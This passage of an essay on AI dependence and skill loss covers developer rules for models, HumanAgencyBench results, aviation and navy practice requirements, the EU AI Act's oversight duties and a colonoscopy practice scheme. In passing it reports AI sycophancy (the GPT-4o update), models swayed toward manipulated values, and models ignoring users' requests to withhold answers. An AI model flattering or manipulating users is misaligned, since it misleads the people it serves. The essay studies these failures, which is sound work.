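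Mehra and colleagues report promising feedback from inside the company but have not yet published a test with users. The programmer chooses when to open the queue, which protects her concentration but also lets her keep putting it off. She would also be explaining code instead of writing it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who questioned the AI about its code scored well afterwards, but they had chosen to ask. SHIELD may work best if an employer sets aside half an hour a week for the questions, which would also make clear how much working time it takes.

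### What developers tell their models

A developer can also write rules about dependence for a model to follow everywhere, as Anthropic did in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives, but also to consider their long-term flourishing and not only what they want at the moment. Claude should not encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their real interest.

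Anthropic's test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude should just provide it. If they have said they want to improve, Claude should take that into account. This roughly matches the argument that an assistant should hold back help only with the person's agreement. But Anthropic also lets Claude act on a reasonable inference that dependence is bad for someone, and that inference could be wrong.

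At the end of 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec treated dependence mainly as an emotional matter. OpenAI had added a section that October telling its models to support users' ties with other people and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. It left protecting users' skills more to developers. In an example from the first version, published in May 2024, a developer configures the model as a maths tutor that doesn't just give answers. When a pupil tells it to ignore this and solve the problem, the model keeps tutoring because the developer's instructions rank above the user's.

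OpenAI's approach works well for a school, which can set the rule and stop pupils from cancelling it. It does less for an adult using ordinary ChatGPT, who would have to ask for restraint himself. Anthropic's rule could protect him without his asking, but he would have to trust Claude's judgement about what he would endorse. Training can also pull a model away from its company's written rules, as the sycophantic update to GPT-4o showed.

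### How models behave when tested

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 AI models for six behaviours that the researchers think support human agency. For each behaviour, an AI model wrote thousands of messages from imaginary users, and the researchers kept 500 varied ones to send to the 25 models. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then marked each reply out of ten, deducting points for listed faults.

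| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score | Notable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out something crucial | 24.2% | GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude-4.1-Opus scored 62–81% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, above money | 42.1% | Meta 56.2%, Anthropic 25.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a dense paragraph | 39.6% | xAI 50.6% |
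| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% | Anthropic 59.5%, xAI 17.8% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% | Claude-4.1-Opus 62.0%, GPT-5 42.9% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes that the model become, say, a partner or adviser | 33.0% | Two Claude 3.5 models above 90%, Claude-4-Sonnet 12.7% |

The learning test bears most directly on skill. Its users had asked the model not to state the answer, but the typical reply explained every step and then stated it. A model that does this can't yet reliably withhold an answer even when asked, let alone judge when to do so without being asked.

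Some of the other scores depend on debatable values. A model loses points for recommending a course of action, even to someone who has asked it to decide. It also loses points for making a good guess instead of asking a clarifying question, though an experienced user might prefer the guess. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge such disagreements and advise against treating the benchmark as a ranking or a score to maximise.

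The marking is also uncertain, though perhaps no worse than people's. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, o3's ratings scored 0.58 for agreement with the average of several human raters, compared with 0.32 for individual raters' agreement with the average of the others. Each test consists of a single message and reply, so a model could pass them all and still make someone dependent over many conversations.

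More capable models don't automatically support agency better. Anthropic's scores on social boundaries fell from about 90 per cent to between 12 and 24 per cent in one generation, while its models became more capable. The earlier models could maintain these boundaries, so the fall presumably reflects how Anthropic trained the later ones.

The newest of these models came out in 2025, before Anthropic's constitution, so their scores can't show whether that document changed anything. Sharma and colleagues' study of real conversations, from December 2025, is later, but it covers only Claude and uses different measures. Running the same 3,000 tests on each new model would at least show whether behaviour is changing in line with the written rules.

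### Practice kept up by rule

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been trying for more than a decade to keep pilots able to fly without automation. In January 2013, after an analysis of flight data showed an increase in manual handling errors, it issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload is low. The alert was advisory, but since 2019 the FAA has also required airlines to train pilots in simulators on manual tasks such as flying an instrument approach or continuing safely without a reliable airspeed reading.

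It is hard to say whether the advice worked. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA couldn't tell how often airline pilots flew by hand, so it didn't know whether they had followed its advice. The advice may also have focused on the skill that holds up better, since Casner and colleagues found pilots better at handling the aircraft than at keeping track of where they were. Pilots don't practise keeping track of their position when they steer by hand while a computer shows them where to go.

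The US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation, which means finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, in the late 1990s. It restored the subject in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam or hack satellite navigation. The first students got only about three hours of instruction, enough to learn what a sextant does but not to become good at using one. There seems to be no public evidence of how accurately Navy officers could navigate by the sun and stars today.

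Even so, a short course in celestial navigation may be worth the little time it takes, because it helps keep some people able to teach it properly if satellites fail for a long time. The Navy could also turn to the merchant marine, where international rules had continued to require officers to learn the subject.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and medicine, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Under Article 26, whoever uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

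These duties have not taken effect, so there is no evidence yet of what they achieve. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

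Article 14 doesn't require anyone to practise without the system. A hospital could comply on the first day with doctors who had worked unaided for twenty years, but the rule sets no schedule for maintaining their ability to work that way. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which prompting doctors to think while making a decision reduced errors more than teaching them about such errors in advance.

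### A design for one hospital

Colonoscopy is a good example for working out what a stronger rule would involve, because hospitals already count how often doctors find adenomas. The hospital and figures below are invented, except that the doctors' unaided rates match those in the Polish study. Ten doctors do 4,000 examinations a year. They find an adenoma in 28 per cent of patients without AI and in 33 per cent with it.

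The doctors need to stay able to recognise an adenoma without a mark on the screen, judge whether a marked spot is worth removing, and move the camera slowly and thoroughly enough to see the whole bowel. Careful camera work matters even if the software never fails, because the software can't mark what the camera doesn't show. The doctors can leave some other tasks, such as timing the examination, to the software.

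A computer picks one examination in five at random for practice, which gives each doctor 80 a year. In these, the software runs but hides its marks until the doctor has finished a stretch of bowel. It then shows any spot she missed, and she goes back to look. She gets practice and immediate correction, and the hospital learns what she found by herself. The draw excludes patients at unusually high risk, and any patient can decline.

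The one-in-five proportion is based on how many examinations the hospital needs to measure the doctors' skill, because nobody knows how much practice maintains it. If the doctors' unaided rate fell from 28 to 22 per cent between one year and the next, 800 practice examinations in each year would give the hospital about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. A single doctor's rate is much less reliable, because over 80 examinations it could be 10 percentage points too high or too low by chance.

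The hospital should therefore also test each doctor once a year, without the software, on recorded videos in which experts have already located the adenomas. This harms no patients, and a doctor may look more carefully when she knows the software won't show her what she missed. Videos can't test how she moves the camera, so the hospital should also record how long she spends looking during real colonoscopies.

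This practice would put some patients at risk. If the hospital simply switched the software off for 800 examinations, doctors would miss an adenoma in about 40 patients that they would have found with it. Most adenomas never become cancer, and a later examination may find them, but some would do harm. If showing the software's marks late lets doctors catch the adenoma in four out of five of these patients, the number missed falls to about 8. At two extra minutes each, the practice examinations would also take about 27 hours of doctors' time a year.

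The benefit may be small. If the software is out of action for 80 examinations a year and practice prevents the whole fall in detection from 28 to 22 per cent, about 5 patients avoid a missed adenoma. Either version of the practice would itself cause more patients than that to have an adenoma missed, so preparing for breakdowns is not enough to justify it.

Practice could be justified by its effect on ordinary work, because a doctor whose attention has slipped may also find less with the software on. If practice prevented a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the detection rate across the other 3,200 examinations, it would save about 3 more patients, and delaying the marks would break even. Switching the software off would need a benefit of about 1.1 points to break even. The hospital should therefore delay the marks. Ten doctors are too few to measure the benefit, so it should also join other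 hospitals in a trial that assigns some doctors to practise and others not.

Trainees need a different arrangement. A trainee can work from a screen without the software's marks while an experienced doctor watches a second screen that shows them and, if the trainee misses something, speaks up before the camera moves on. Patients lose little, and the trainee still does all the looking herself. The hospital has to pay for the senior doctor's time, even in years when the software works perfectly.
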